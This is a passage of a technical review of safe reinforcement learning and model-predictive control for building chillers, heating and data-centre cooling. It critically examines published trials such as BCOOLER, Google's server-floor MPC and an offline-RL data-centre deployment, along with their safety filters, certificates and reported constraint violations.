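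Ten neural networks then evaluate each candidate. Each takes 50 sensor readings and the 12 settings and returns 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are the highest or lowest values that the constrained measurements will reach in that time. For an upper limit, the network predicts the peak, so the program can check the whole 15 minutes by comparing one number with the limit.

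The ten networks have the same structure, but they start training from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. They tend to agree about situations that occur often in the data and to disagree about rare ones. BCOOLER uses this disagreement as its safety margin. For an upper limit $u$, it keeps a candidate $a$ only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the ten predictions, $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ was 1 in the trials. A candidate has to pass this check for all 24 measurements.

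In 95% of decisions, BCOOLER sends the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted power plus one standard deviation, which favors savings that the networks predict consistently. In the other 5%, it explores by picking a remaining candidate at random, with higher odds for those whose predicted power minus one standard deviation is low. At 288 decisions a day, it runs about 14 experiments a day on a working plant, all with commands that have passed the filter.

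As an example with invented numbers, suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F for the next 15 minutes and only five candidates are left to compare.

| Candidate | Predicted peak (°F) | Standard deviation (°F) | Sum (°F) | Filter | Predicted power (kW) | Standard deviation (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.1 | 0.2 | 44.3 | keep | 412 | 4 |
| B | 44.6 | 0.3 | 44.9 | keep | 398 | 5 |
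| C | 44.3 | 0.3 | 44.6 | keep | 396 | 12 |
| D | 44.8 | 0.4 | 45.2 | discard | 391 | 6 |
| E | 44.4 | 0.9 | 45.3 | discard | 380 | 15 |

All five candidates have a predicted peak below the limit. The filter discards D because its peak is too close to 45 °F. It also discards E, whose predicted peak is lower than B's, because the networks' predictions for it differ by almost a degree. Of the other three, B has the lowest power plus standard deviation, at 403 kW, so BCOOLER would normally send B. In an exploratory step, C would be the most likely choice. Without the margin, the program would have sent E, which scores 395 kW, so the margin adds 8 kW, or 2% of the plant's power, in this example.

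### What a margin of one standard deviation covers

The standard deviation measures the disagreement between networks, which leaves out part of the prediction error. Even if it covered the full error, and the errors followed a bell curve, a command exactly at the edge of the filter would violate its limit 16% of the time, a thin margin for a plant with 24 limits.

The networks learn to predict the average peak for a given situation, but the actual peak also depends on things that sensors can't measure in advance, such as a lecture hall filling up. With enough data, all ten networks converge on the same average, but the actual peak still varies around it as much as before. Suppose the networks' predictions agree to within 0.1 °F, but sudden changes in load move the actual peak by a standard deviation of 0.5 °F. A command that barely passes the filter then has a predicted peak only 0.1 °F below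 the limit and violates the limit 42% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would require a margin of 0.82 °F.

Choosing the cheapest candidate that passes the filter adds to the problem. Among thousands of candidates, some pass only because the networks underestimate their peaks, and the choice favors these because commands close to a limit tend to be cheap.

*A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024) proposes a different measure of uncertainty, the variance of a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model whose predictions become less certain where data are sparse. This measure too is meant to capture gaps in the data. Shi and Jones instead base their margin on past prediction errors, so it includes chance variation as well as gaps in the model's knowledge. BCOOLER could have done the same by recording how often its predicted peaks fell below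 the measured ones.

The 15-minute horizon is another restriction. It is long enough for controlling a pump, whose flow responds within about five minutes, but too short for choosing how many chillers to run, because a rule allows a chiller to switch on and off at most once every two hours. Before switching one off, the program would have to predict whether the others could carry the load for two hours, so the team left that choice to fixed rules based on engineering knowledge and past data. The team also removed the program's control over the order in which chillers take turns, which operators change only every few weeks. The two trials therefore tested the learned filter only on short-term consequences.

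### Three months of alternating days

Each trial lasted about three months, and the results for one cover 19 July to 1 November 2021. BCOOLER and the existing rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so that both ran in similar weather and on every day of the week. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch because the plant was still responding to the previous day's settings.

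Alternating the controllers doesn't by itself make the days comparable, so the researchers grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, the order in which the original paper introduces the sites.

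Because the researchers compared hours with equal load, if BCOOLER had saved energy by delivering less cooling, they would have compared its hours with low-load hours under the existing rules. The savings therefore measure how efficiently the plant produced a given amount of cooling. They don't show whether the buildings received enough cooling. The paper infers the occupants' comfort from the plant's constraints and reports no room temperatures or complaints.

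Engineers had tuned the existing rules while preparing the plants for the trials, so the baseline was better than usual, and Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant. Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers used less power. BCOOLER saved most in cool weather and at low load. It saved least when the plant had the least spare cooling, because there are fewer options for control when the machines run near full capacity.

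Savings also grew during a trial. Luo and colleagues suggest more training data, milder weather and software fixes as possible reasons. They had no time to test each change separately, so the trials show how the whole system performed, with repairs made along the way, but not how much the filter contributed.

### How often the plants stayed within their limits

The paper's opening pages describe the savings as achieved "while satisfying system constraints". The only evidence for this is a chart of how well BCOOLER and the existing rules satisfied each observation constraint. According to its caption, BCOOLER satisfied them "most of the time at a comparable rate" to the rules, so both controllers sometimes violated constraints.

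The chart covers only one of the two trials, and neither the caption nor the text gives a percentage. The results are averages for each constraint, so they don't show how often at least one constraint was violated. If BCOOLER met each of the 24 constraints 99% of the time, at least one could still be violated up to 24% of the time. BCOOLER controlled the plant for about 1,080 hours over three months of alternating days, so 1% is about 11 hours for each constraint. The paper doesn't report how far the measurements went beyond their limits or how long the longest violation lasted.

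The averages are harder to interpret for three reasons. The limits changed during the trial, so a temperature that counted as a violation in one month may have been acceptable in the next. The plant reverted to the existing rules if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by too much, which would have cut short its worst violations. It is also unclear from the paper whether the chart omits the two hours after each change of controller, when a plant may be more likely to overshoot.

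The comparison with the existing rules is still informative because a plant under its normal control also exceeds the limits its managers write down, so zero violations would have been the wrong standard. The chart supports the claim that BCOOLER was about as compliant as well-tuned rules in one plant over one season. Rawat similarly treats the work as two field experiments, not as evidence of a lasting rollout.

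### Turning operators' judgment into 83 constraints

Before the trials, the team worked with Trane and the facility managers to write down 59 constraints on commands and 24 on measurements. The managers had never needed such a list. They could tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but found it hard to express every such problem in advance as a formula.

One limit on a water temperature $t_1$ had this form:

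$$t_1 \le \min\!\Big(h_3,\; 3 + \max\!\big(h_1,\; \min\!\big(l_1,\; l_1 + \tfrac{h_1 - l_1}{h_2 - l_2}(o_1 - l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

The other symbols are sensor readings and values that the facility manager may change. The limit is 3 degrees above a line that slopes as $o_1$ changes and levels off at both ends, but it can never exceed $h_3$. Suppose, with invented values, that $o_1$ is the outdoor temperature, that the line falls from 48 °F on a 60 °F day to 42 °F on an 80 °F day, and that the ceiling $h_3$ is 50 °F. The water may then be no warmer than 48 °F when it is 70 °F outside, and no warmer than 45 °F when it is 80 °F outside. If the day warms from 70 °F in the morning to 80 °F in the afternoon, water that stays at 47 °F complies in the morning but violates the limit in the afternoon, even though the command has not changed.

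Constraints on commands can also contradict one another. Suppose a chiller's setpoint is at 46 °F and may move by at most 1 °F at each step, but another constraint requires 44 °F or less as soon as the load passes a threshold. At that point, no setpoint satisfies both constraints. In some control steps, the 59 constraints and the filter together left BCOOLER with no command to send, though the paper doesn't describe the actual conflicts. The existing control rules then took over, and the engineers had to work out with Trane which constraints had conflicted.

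Other constraints were stricter than normal operation required. Some limits on measurements were so tight that both BCOOLER and the existing rules violated them. The team also regularly compared the two controllers and found that the existing rules sometimes sent commands that BCOOLER would have chosen too if its constraints had allowed them. The team and Trane relaxed these constraints.

Relaxing the limits was reasonable, since they were a first attempt at describing what the operators considered acceptable, and the plants already ran outside them. It also made the comparison fairer, because both controllers could then use the same commands. But the people relaxing the limits knew that doing so would help the optimizer save energy. The paper doesn't list the changes with their dates, old and new values, and reasons, which an outside reader would need to tell whether each change corrected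 a mistake or weakened a protection.

The sensors also introduced errors. Some readings were missing, stuck at one value or physically impossible, and some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints. If a program compares Celsius readings with an upper limit in Fahrenheit, it will miss violations. The team turned the faults it found at the first site into a checklist, which made the second site quicker to set up.

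### Predictions that barely depended on the command

The filter can distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones only if the predictions change with the command. In early versions, they often didn't, because the training data came from the existing fixed rules, which had sent many of the same commands throughout the records. A network could predict the next 15 minutes well from the sensor readings alone, so it learned to ignore the commands.

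A filter based on such a network is useless, because if the predicted peak is the same for every candidate, either all 100,000 pass or none do. The safety margin doesn't help either, since ten networks trained on the same uninformative data can make nearly the same predictions. The usual accuracy test won't reveal the fault, because the networks predict the old data accurately.

To find it, the team tested how the predictions responded to a change in a single setting. For example, an engineer takes a recorded moment when the chiller setpoint was 42 °F, raises it by half a degree, and compares the predicted change in energy use with what is known about the plant. The expected changes came from cooling experts and from the records. In mild weather, for instance, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling) but less than one at 800 tons. The team combined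 a few dozen such relationships into a score, which became its main criterion for deploying a new model.

The networks improved when the team restricted their inputs. Engineers selected 50 of the 176 available sensor readings and gave each group of predictions only the readings and settings relevant to it. The team accepted that this sometimes made the ordinary accuracy worse. The networks still failed to capture some relationships, such as the effect of the number of condenser pumps. The team then trained them only on BCOOLER's own data and left out the data recorded under the existing rules, although there was about ten times as much of it.

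The networks thus learned the effects of commands mainly from those BCOOLER had tried on the real plant. The first weeks of operation are therefore the riskiest, because the filter has the least relevant data then. Luo and colleagues report constraint satisfaction only as an average over the trial, which doesn't show whether violations were more common early on.

### A 47 °F setpoint for a 45 °F limit

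Temperature sensors drift over the years, and recalibrating them makes their readings jump. BCOOLER learned to work around one such error. Its goal here was to make the supply water as warm as possible, which reduces the chillers' work. The upper limit was 45 °F (7.2 °C), measured by a master sensor in the supply. Each chiller's controller holds the setpoint using a separate sensor at that chiller's outlet.

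The chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the master sensor, so with a setpoint of 45 °F, the master sensor showed 43 °F, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned the difference from the data and sent a setpoint of 47 °F. The master sensor then showed 45 °F, which was at the limit.

Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and by the written constraint it was one, since the limit applied to the master sensor. But the water may not have been at 45 °F, because the sensors differed by 2 °F and we can't tell from that difference which of them was wrong.

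| If the error is in | Actual water temperature with a 45 °F setpoint | Actual water temperature with a 47 °F setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| the chiller's sensor (reads 2 °F too high) | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| the master sensor (reads 2 °F too low) | 45 °F | 47 °F |

If the chiller's sensor was wrong, BCOOLER removed 2 °F of unnecessary cooling. If the master sensor was wrong, the old setpoint had been correct, and BCOOLER sent the buildings water 2 °F warmer than the limit allows while the records showed full compliance. Both sensors could also have been partly wrong.

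Some evidence supports the first explanation. A chart of sensor drift at one plant shows the readings jumping when technicians recalibrated the chiller sensors, so those sensors had been inaccurate at least once. But the paper doesn't connect that recalibration to the 47 °F case, and it mentions no check against a third thermometer, which would have settled the question.

If a sensor error makes a limit look further away than it is, an optimizer that runs at that limit will cross the real one. With fixed rules, a master sensor that reads 2 °F low only makes the water look colder than it is. With BCOOLER, the same fault leads to warmer water within a day or so of retraining. Repairs are also risky. If a technician corrects the chiller's sensor overnight, a setpoint of 47 °F produces water that really is at 47 °F the next morning, but the networks have months of data in which this setpoint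 was safe. A plant that uses such a controller therefore needs independent checks on the sensors that define its limits, and its operators should treat a recalibration as a change to the controller.

### Moving a command to the nearest permitted one

BCOOLER picks from a list of candidates, which works because a plant with twelve settings allows a search within a minute. Many RL programs instead use a policy network that returns a single command. If that command is unsafe, a filter has to replace it. A projection layer does this by moving the command $\hat u$ to the nearest point in the set $\mathcal{C}$ of permitted commands:

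$$u = \arg\min_{u' \in \mathcal{C}} \tfrac12 \lVert u' - \hat u \rVert^2$$

Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, made this step part of the network, so that training takes the correction into account. They tested the method on a simulated 600-square-metre space at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where the program sets the temperature of the heating water. A sequence of water temperatures is permitted if a simple linear model predicts that the space will stay between 21.9 and 25.5 °C whenever it is occupied in the next three hours.

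The network had learned from a controller that turned the heating up only when people arrived. With the projection layer, it preheated the room from the first days, because the permitted set excluded a late start. The program used 4% less heating than the best earlier RL program in the same simulation, though this difference was smaller than the spread between training runs. On some cold mornings the room was still too cold, because three hours of full heating were not enough. With a longer planning horizon, the program could have prevented this by starting the heating earlier.

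Even when the heating has capacity to spare, the projection guarantees only that the linear model predicts no violation. That model had a typical error of 0.14 °C, and the method also relies on forecasts of weather and occupancy. In a second simulation, of voltages in an electricity grid with solar panels, Chen and colleagues knew their linear model's largest possible error. They reduced the permitted set by that amount, and the voltage stayed within its limits in all 604,800 one-second steps. Most buildings have no comparable bound, because their occupants can do things like open a window.

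Projection has been tested in the field on a small scale. *COHORT* (2020) describes a system that reduces peaks in electricity demand by shifting when many air conditioners use power. Each home projects the requested power onto the set of power profiles that keep its temperature within a 1 °C band. For 15 days in July 2020, the system ran the air conditioner in its first author's Pittsburgh apartment, together with simulated homes. Chen and colleagues state that the projection was sufficient to keep the temperature within its band. The test involved only one real air conditioner, whereas BCOOLER had 83 constraints at each step, but it provides field evidence for a comfort limit, which the BCOOLER trials do not.

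A filter can also guarantee one limit while leaving another unprotected. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) used a filter to keep heating within an energy allowance that a grid operator requests for a few hours. The filter divides the remaining energy by the remaining time and adjusts the RL program's command around that average. If 6 kWh are left for eight quarter-hours, the average is 0.75 kWh per step. The energy limit is in effect an action constraint, because the controller's own valve determines how much heat the room draws, so the controller can keep the limit without predicting the room temperature. In a simulation based on data from a real apartment in Switzerland, the filtered controller met every energy request, but keeping to the energy limit slightly increased comfort violations compared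 with RL alone.

### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions aim for a stronger guarantee: a system that starts within its limits stays there indefinitely. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition. A function $h(x)$ of the system's state is zero or positive in the safe region, and the filter changes a command as little as possible so that

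$$\dot h(x,u) + \kappa\,h(x) \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ under command $u$, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant (the general form allows other increasing functions of $h$). The state may move toward the limit, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the limit it has to stop.

In the single-store model of the Brussels house, for example, let $h = T - 21.5$, so that the safe region is 21.5 °C and above, and let $\kappa$ be 0.5 per hour. The outdoor temperature is 0 °C. At 22.5 °C, the house may cool by up to 0.5 degrees an hour. With the heating off it cools by only 0.45 degrees an hour, so the filter allows the heating to stay off. At 22 °C, the house may cool by up to 0.25 degrees an hour, and the filter raises any heating command below 1.9 kW to 1.9 kW. At 21.5 °C, the filter requires at least 4.3 kW, which is the rate at which the house is losing heat.

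This works as long as the limit is constant. In Brussels, the lower limit rises from 17.5 to 21.5 °C at 20:00, and a house still at 17.5 °C at 19:59 cannot warm up in time, whatever the filter does. A valid barrier function therefore needs a boundary that rises during the afternoon and marks the lowest temperature from which full heating still reaches 21.5 °C by 20:00. At about 15:45, this boundary is 19 °C if it is 0 °C outside and about 19.4 °C if it is −5 °C outside. A function designed for the milder day would therefore wrongly classify a house at 19.2 °C as safe on the colder day. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* describes applying a barrier function as easy and identifies finding a valid one for equipment with limited power as the main difficulty.

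The building example in *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) is a numerical model of four rooms. It avoids much of the difficulty of controlling a real building because it fixes the outdoor temperature at 0 °C and assumes that the heaters reach any requested temperature at once.

When engineers have no equations for a system, they can learn a model from data and base the barrier function on it. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this approach, but only on simulated machines. With a model error of about a thousandth, the filter worked well, and a drone stayed within its altitude limits. For two walking robots, the model error was large, and $h$ remained far below zero throughout training. The filter was still running, but almost any command satisfied its condition.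 BCOOLER's early networks failed in a similar way, since a filter could be in place and have no effect because the model behind it was poor.

### A certificate for a finished policy

The methods so far check each command during operation. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, from August 2026, instead checks a trained policy once, before use. In its simulation of eight small houses at a research site in Morocco, every zone must stay between 20 and 26 °C.

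The check is based on Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how much an output can change for each unit of change in an input. If the policy and the building both have known constants, then any situation close to a recorded one must lead to a temperature close to the recorded result. The largest possible difference is

$$r = d_z\,L_z + d_{\bar z}\,L_{\bar z} + d_x\,L_u\,L_\theta + d_w\,L_w$$

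The $L$ terms are Lipschitz constants for the zone temperatures, the other variables (such as weather and occupancy), the command, the policy and the disturbances. Each $d$ is the largest distance between a possible situation and the nearest recorded one. If every recorded temperature is at least $r$ inside the limits, no situation within the limits can lead to a violation at the next step or, by the same argument, at any later step.

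The study obtained $r$ = 0.997 °C. Its published "safety margin" of 2.003 °C is half the width of the permitted band, 3 °C, minus $r$. The margin is therefore half the width of the band left after subtracting 0.997 °C from each side, not the distance the rooms kept from their limits. The theorem requires every recorded temperature to lie in this narrower band, between about 21.0 and 25.0 °C. The study reports only that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C, which is not enough to satisfy the theorem.

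The inputs to the formula are also weaker than the theorem requires. The policy's constant is a true upper bound, computed from the network's weights, but the building's constants are only the largest ratios found in simulated data, which may lack more extreme cases. One of them, 34.6, implies that a room one degree warmer now could be almost 35 degrees warmer ten minutes later. No real room behaves like this, so the figure probably reflects other differences between the situations compared. The distances, measured from each recorded situation to its nearest recorded neighbor, show how densely the data cover the situations that occurred. But the theorem applies to all possible situations, each described by 84 numbers, including heat waves and parties that the simulation's fixed schedules never produce.

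The certificate also applies to a different policy from the one that produced the published comfort and energy results. The uncertified policy had at least one zone outside the band 15.4% of the time, compared with 46.6% under the rule-based baseline, and used 2.4% less energy. For the certificate, the researchers retrained the policy with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort, because policies that put more weight on energy ran closer to the limits and were harder to certify. They don't report how much energy the certified policy used, so it is unclear whether any of the savings remained.

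## Learning without breaking limits: cooling data centres

BCOOLER's networks learned the effects of commands mainly from the ones BCOOLER had tried itself. Any controller that learns from data is limited in the same way by what has been tried. If a fan has run at 60% for a year, the records don't show what happens at 50%, and someone has to run it at 50% to find out. In a server room, this experiment can go wrong quickly. *TESLA* (Geng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that on a small test installation, the air in front of the servers warmed by about 1 °C a minute when the air conditioner nearly stopped. Once cooling resumed, the air took twice as long to cool back down.

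A penalty in the reward doesn't solve this because, as Wang, Cao and colleagues point out in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a program that learns from penalties has to experience enough unsafe states before it can avoid them. A team at Google dealt with the problem by restricting the experiments, and a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing did so by learning from old records without experimenting.

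Both worked on cooling the server room itself. Server racks stand in rows between cold aisles and hot aisles. Air-handling units at the edge of the room blow cold air into the cold aisles, the servers draw it in, and their exhaust returns to the units through the hot aisles. Each unit has a fan that controls the airflow and a valve that controls the flow of chilled water. The main limit is on the temperature in the cold aisles.

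### A few hours of random commands on a Google server floor

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, controlled cooling on a large server floor with many dozens of units. VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) describes a separate, plant-level system at Google that checked its commands against operators' constraints. Rawat doesn't count this second system as confirmed RL without a public primary source.

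The controller started with a model that predicted no change at all. For about three hours, it moved every fan and valve at random. The command $u$ for each control followed the rule

$$u[t+1] = \max\!\big(u_{\min},\, \min(u_{\max},\; u[t] + v)\big), \qquad v \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

Every 30 seconds, the rule adds a random step of at most $\Delta$ and keeps the result between $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$. The team based these ranges on historical data and limited the step size because large changes can wear out the hardware.

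Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fan's speed may change by up to 2 percentage points per step. After an hour it has typically drifted about 13 points from where it started, far enough to show how fan speed affects the temperature. But the temperature in an aisle depends on about six nearby units, and if these drift independently, their average speed moves only about 5 points. The model therefore gets clear data on each unit while the cooling in any part of the room changes much less.

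The rule limits only actions, not temperature, so six neighboring fans could all reach their minimum together. In the published reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (NIPS 2018), one reviewer asked whether the team had only limited the step size or had also monitored temperatures at critical points. The final paper describes the limits on range and step, but no temperature at which exploration would have stopped. Safety therefore depended on ranges that left enough cooling even under an unlucky combination of actions. A year earlier, *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) had studied the same problem theoretically: how to learn a linear system to a chosen accuracy without leaving the safe region.

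From the three hours of data, the controller fitted a linear model:

$$x[t] = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x[t-k] + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u[t-k] + C\,d[t-1]$$

Here $x$ contains the temperatures and air pressures, $u$ the fan and valve commands, and $d$ the incoming water temperature and the servers' power use, which the controller can't change. The matrices $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$ hold the coefficients, and five steps cover the last two and a half minutes. Three hours were enough because the team used the room's layout. A cold-aisle temperature depends only on the nearest units, and units in equivalent positions share the same coefficients.

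The controller then switched to MPC. Every 30 seconds it searched for the commands that minimized

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_i \Big[\sum_s q_s\,\big(x_i^s[\tau] - x_{\text{target}}^s\big)^2 + \sum_c r_c\,\big(u_i^c[\tau] - u_{\min}^c\big)^2\Big]$$

The first part penalizes temperatures and pressures that differ from their targets, and the second penalizes fan speed and water use. The sums run over the planning horizon, the units, the measurements $s$ and the controls $c$, with weights $q_s$ and $r_c$. Only the ranges and step sizes of the commands were hard constraints.

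The aim was to keep temperature and pressure close to their upper bounds without exceeding them. The pressure here is the difference between the hot and cold aisles, which keeps cool air flowing through the servers. The formula contains targets but no bounds, so the protection came from how far below the bounds the team set the targets. The paper reports deviations from the targets, but not the targets or the bounds.

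### What the exploration achieved

To test whether random exploration was worthwhile, the team fitted the same kind of model to three data sets and let each version control the floor's cooling for about a day. The table shows how often a cold aisle was both within 0.25 °C of its target temperature and within 0.004 inches of water (about 1 pascal) of its target pressure. The cost is a relative measure of fan power and water use during those times.

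| Training data | Close to both targets | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 85.8% | 110.2 |
| 1 week of records from the old controllers | 77.2% | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of the controller's own best guesses | 87.9% | 140.4 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the exploration but produced a worse controller. The old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. A model can learn to predict the air temperature from the water temperature alone, without using the valve setting, just as BCOOLER's early networks made predictions without using the commands.

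Exploration mainly reduced the cost. The version that never deliberately explored stayed near its targets slightly more often but cost 27% more. It ran on a day with warmer incoming water, which explains part of the gap. When Lazic and colleagues compared only periods with similar water temperature and server load, it still cost 18 to 31% more.

The paper doesn't report how often a temperature exceeded its upper bound, and none of these percentages measures that. The other 14% of the data from the exploration model includes aisles that were too cold and pressures that were slightly off. The controller also used the median reading from each local group of sensors. This protects against a broken sensor, but the median can stay the same when two of five sensors in a group show a hot spot.

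The old controllers were local PID loops, one per unit. For comparison, the team gave the MPC the same target, the fixed offset above the water temperature. They ran it for a day and compared the results with a week of the old control. Each was near its targets about 74% of the time, and in those periods the MPC cost 6% less to run. It was cheaper in most conditions, but more expensive when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. With targets for the cold aisles instead, the saving was 9%, which Lazic and colleagues attribute partly to running at slightly higher values. At least part of the saving came from coordinating the units, since the 6% didn't depend on a warmer target. But the comparison leaves out the quarter of the data furthest from the targets, where any violations would be.

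### Learning from records alone

Random commands are hard to justify to an operator whose customers own the servers. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a policy entirely on old records, which is called offline RL. The records came from two server rooms in a commercial data center in China that hosts a large video-sharing site. They covered 20 months in Room A and 15 months in Room B, at five-minute intervals.

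Offline RL characteristically fails on commands that the old controllers never sent, because it has no data on them. The network that estimates a command's long-run reward overestimates some of them by chance, and a policy trained to maximize that estimate moves toward the overestimated commands. Ordinary RL would try these commands and correct the estimates, but in offline RL the errors only appear after deployment. The records here covered a narrow range of commands because the old controllers rarely changed their settings.

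The study's first remedy is a graph network that represents sensors and cooling units as points and connects each sensor to the sensors and units near it. This structure builds in the fact that a fan mostly affects the aisle next to it, which the network would otherwise have to learn from limited data. It reduced prediction error, especially several steps ahead.

The second is time-reversal symmetry. The model compresses the state of the room into a list of numbers $z_s$ and the commands into $z_a$. One network, $f$, predicts how $z_s$ will change over the next step. Another, $g$, starts from the later state and predicts the change back. Training penalizes any disagreement:

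$$\ell_{\text{sym}} = \big\lVert f(z_s, z_a) + g\big(z_s + f(z_s, z_a),\, z_a\big) \big\rVert^2$$

If $f$ predicts a change of +0.3, $g$ should predict −0.3 from the state $f$ predicted. This checks whether the two learned models are consistent and doesn't imply that heat flows backwards. A large disagreement suggests that the model has little basis for its prediction. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both networks learned from the same records and can share an error.

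The third remedy keeps the policy $\pi$ close to what the old controllers did:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s, \pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s) - a\big)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}(s, \pi(s))\Big]$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated long-run reward in state $s$, and $a$ is the recorded command. The objective rewards a higher $Q$ and penalises both moving away from $a$ and choosing commands on which the forward and backward models disagree. A larger $\lambda$ allows commands that differ more from the recorded ones. The team tuned $\lambda$ and found that a moderate increase saved more energy.

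### How the temperature limit entered the reward

None of the three remedies contains a temperature limit. The limit appears only as a penalty in the reward:

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\big(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\big) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big)$$

The constant $r_0$ keeps the reward positive. The reward cubes the fan speed $f_m$ of each unit because fan power rises with the cube of speed. The valve opening is $o_m$. $T_n$ is the reading of each cold-aisle sensor, and $\rho_T$ is its limit, 25 °C. $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving each unit, with a limit $\rho_L$ that the paper doesn't give. There is no lower temperature limit. The state also includes humidity readings, but the reward has no term for them.

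The logarithm makes the penalty start before the limit and grow smoothly past it. Its strictness depends on the weights $\beta$, which the team chose so that each term averages 1 over the old records. Suppose the cold aisles used to average 22 °C. If the formula takes temperatures in degrees Celsius, warming every aisle to 25 °C would raise the temperature term from 1 to about 14, while stopping every fan would lower the total by only 1. The penalty would then act almost like a hard limit with a built-in margin.

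However, the study rescales temperatures from 1–40 °C to 0–1 before training and calculates the weights from the preprocessed data. If the formula uses the rescaled temperatures, the same warming raises the temperature term by only 6%, and slowing the fans by 2% would offset this increase. It is unclear from the paper whether the team used rescaled temperatures in the formula.

One experiment suggests that the penalty wasn't what kept the policy within the temperature limit. On a testbed with 22 servers and one air conditioner, the team trained policies with 5 and 10 times the usual weight on the cold-aisle temperature. All of them stayed within the limit, and their energy use changed by only a few percent, in no consistent direction. Zhan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the reward is robust. It could also mean that the pull toward old commands was the main thing keeping the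 policies within the limit. The team acknowledges that a penalty in the reward may not be enough to ensure safety under special conditions.

### 2,000 hours in a working data center

The operator extended the trial in stages. The policy first controlled four units in each room, then six, and finally all 11 in Room A and all 10 in Room B. Every five minutes, it sent fan speeds and valve openings directly to the units it controlled. In the early stages, the other units stayed on their PID controllers and provided a partial backup. The paper describes no automatic hand-back to PID for the tests in which the policy controlled every unit.

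The team smoothed the commands by averaging each output with the previous four. This prevents sudden jumps but delays the response to an emergency. If the policy's output for fan speed suddenly rises by 50 points, the smoothed command rises by 10 points every five minutes and reaches the full increase only after 20 minutes.

The efficiency measure was the energy used by the cooling units as a share of the energy used by the servers.

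| Control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, 5 and 6 May 2024 | 4.42%, 4.32% | 6.03%, 6.04% |
| Policy on four units, 7 May | 3.62% | 5.16% |
| Policy on six units, 23–29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Policy on all units, late October or November | 3.40% | 4.85% |

These are the savings of 14 to 21% given in the paper's abstract, which also reports no violation of any safety or operational constraint in more than 2,000 hours. In the published results, the policy controlled every unit in a room for only about 79 of those hours, 24 in Room A and 55 in Room B. In the longest continuous run, 14 days in June, it controlled four of the ten units in Room B.

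The abstract reports energy savings in the cooling system, but the measurements cover only the units in the server rooms. In Room A, where the servers use 550 kW, the difference is about 5 kW. The policy generally slowed the fans and opened the water valves a little more, which shifts some of the work to the chillers and pumps. When the policy took over all the units, the frequency of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water stayed about the same. The chillers and pumps therefore probably didn't use much more energy, but the team didn't measure the chillers' energy use.

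The September and autumn figures also use a baseline of two days in May. At two takeovers in the autumn, the units' share of energy dropped while the server load stayed steady, which is better evidence that the policy caused the savings.

Zhan and colleagues are recruiting for an industrial AI startup, and the data centre company that supported the trial also funded the research and employs some of its authors. No independent group has reported checking the measurements, though these ties don't make them wrong.

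### Algorithm, narrow commands or spare cooling

The old PID controllers also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C during a 14-day comparison, so a record without violations doesn't distinguish the policy from them. Observing no violations also proves little about rare events.

The rooms evidently had cooling to spare. On 7 May, the policy controlled four of Room A's 11 cooling units, and the 11 units drew a total of 19.9 kW, down from about 24 kW on the two previous days. If all the units had used equal power before and the other seven didn't change, the four used about half as much power as before and, by the cube law, their fans ran about 20% slower. The cold aisles still stayed within their limit.

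The energy saving came from using less air and more cold water, and from a steadier distribution of temperatures, rather than from letting the room get warmer. In a two-day test in Room B, the cold aisles were slightly cooler than under PID, so the temperature limit was hardly tested. The trial supports the claim that offline RL can improve on a cautious controller while staying well inside its limit. It doesn't show whether the policy would respect the limit if exceeding it would save more energy.

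Geng and colleagues put that question to similar methods on a testbed at the same Tsinghua institute, with 21 servers, one air conditioner and a cold-aisle limit of 22 °C. They compared four ways of choosing the setpoint for the air entering the air conditioner:

- a fixed setpoint of 23 °C;
- an MPC based on the Google method, which picked the highest setpoint that kept the predicted cold-aisle temperature below the limit;
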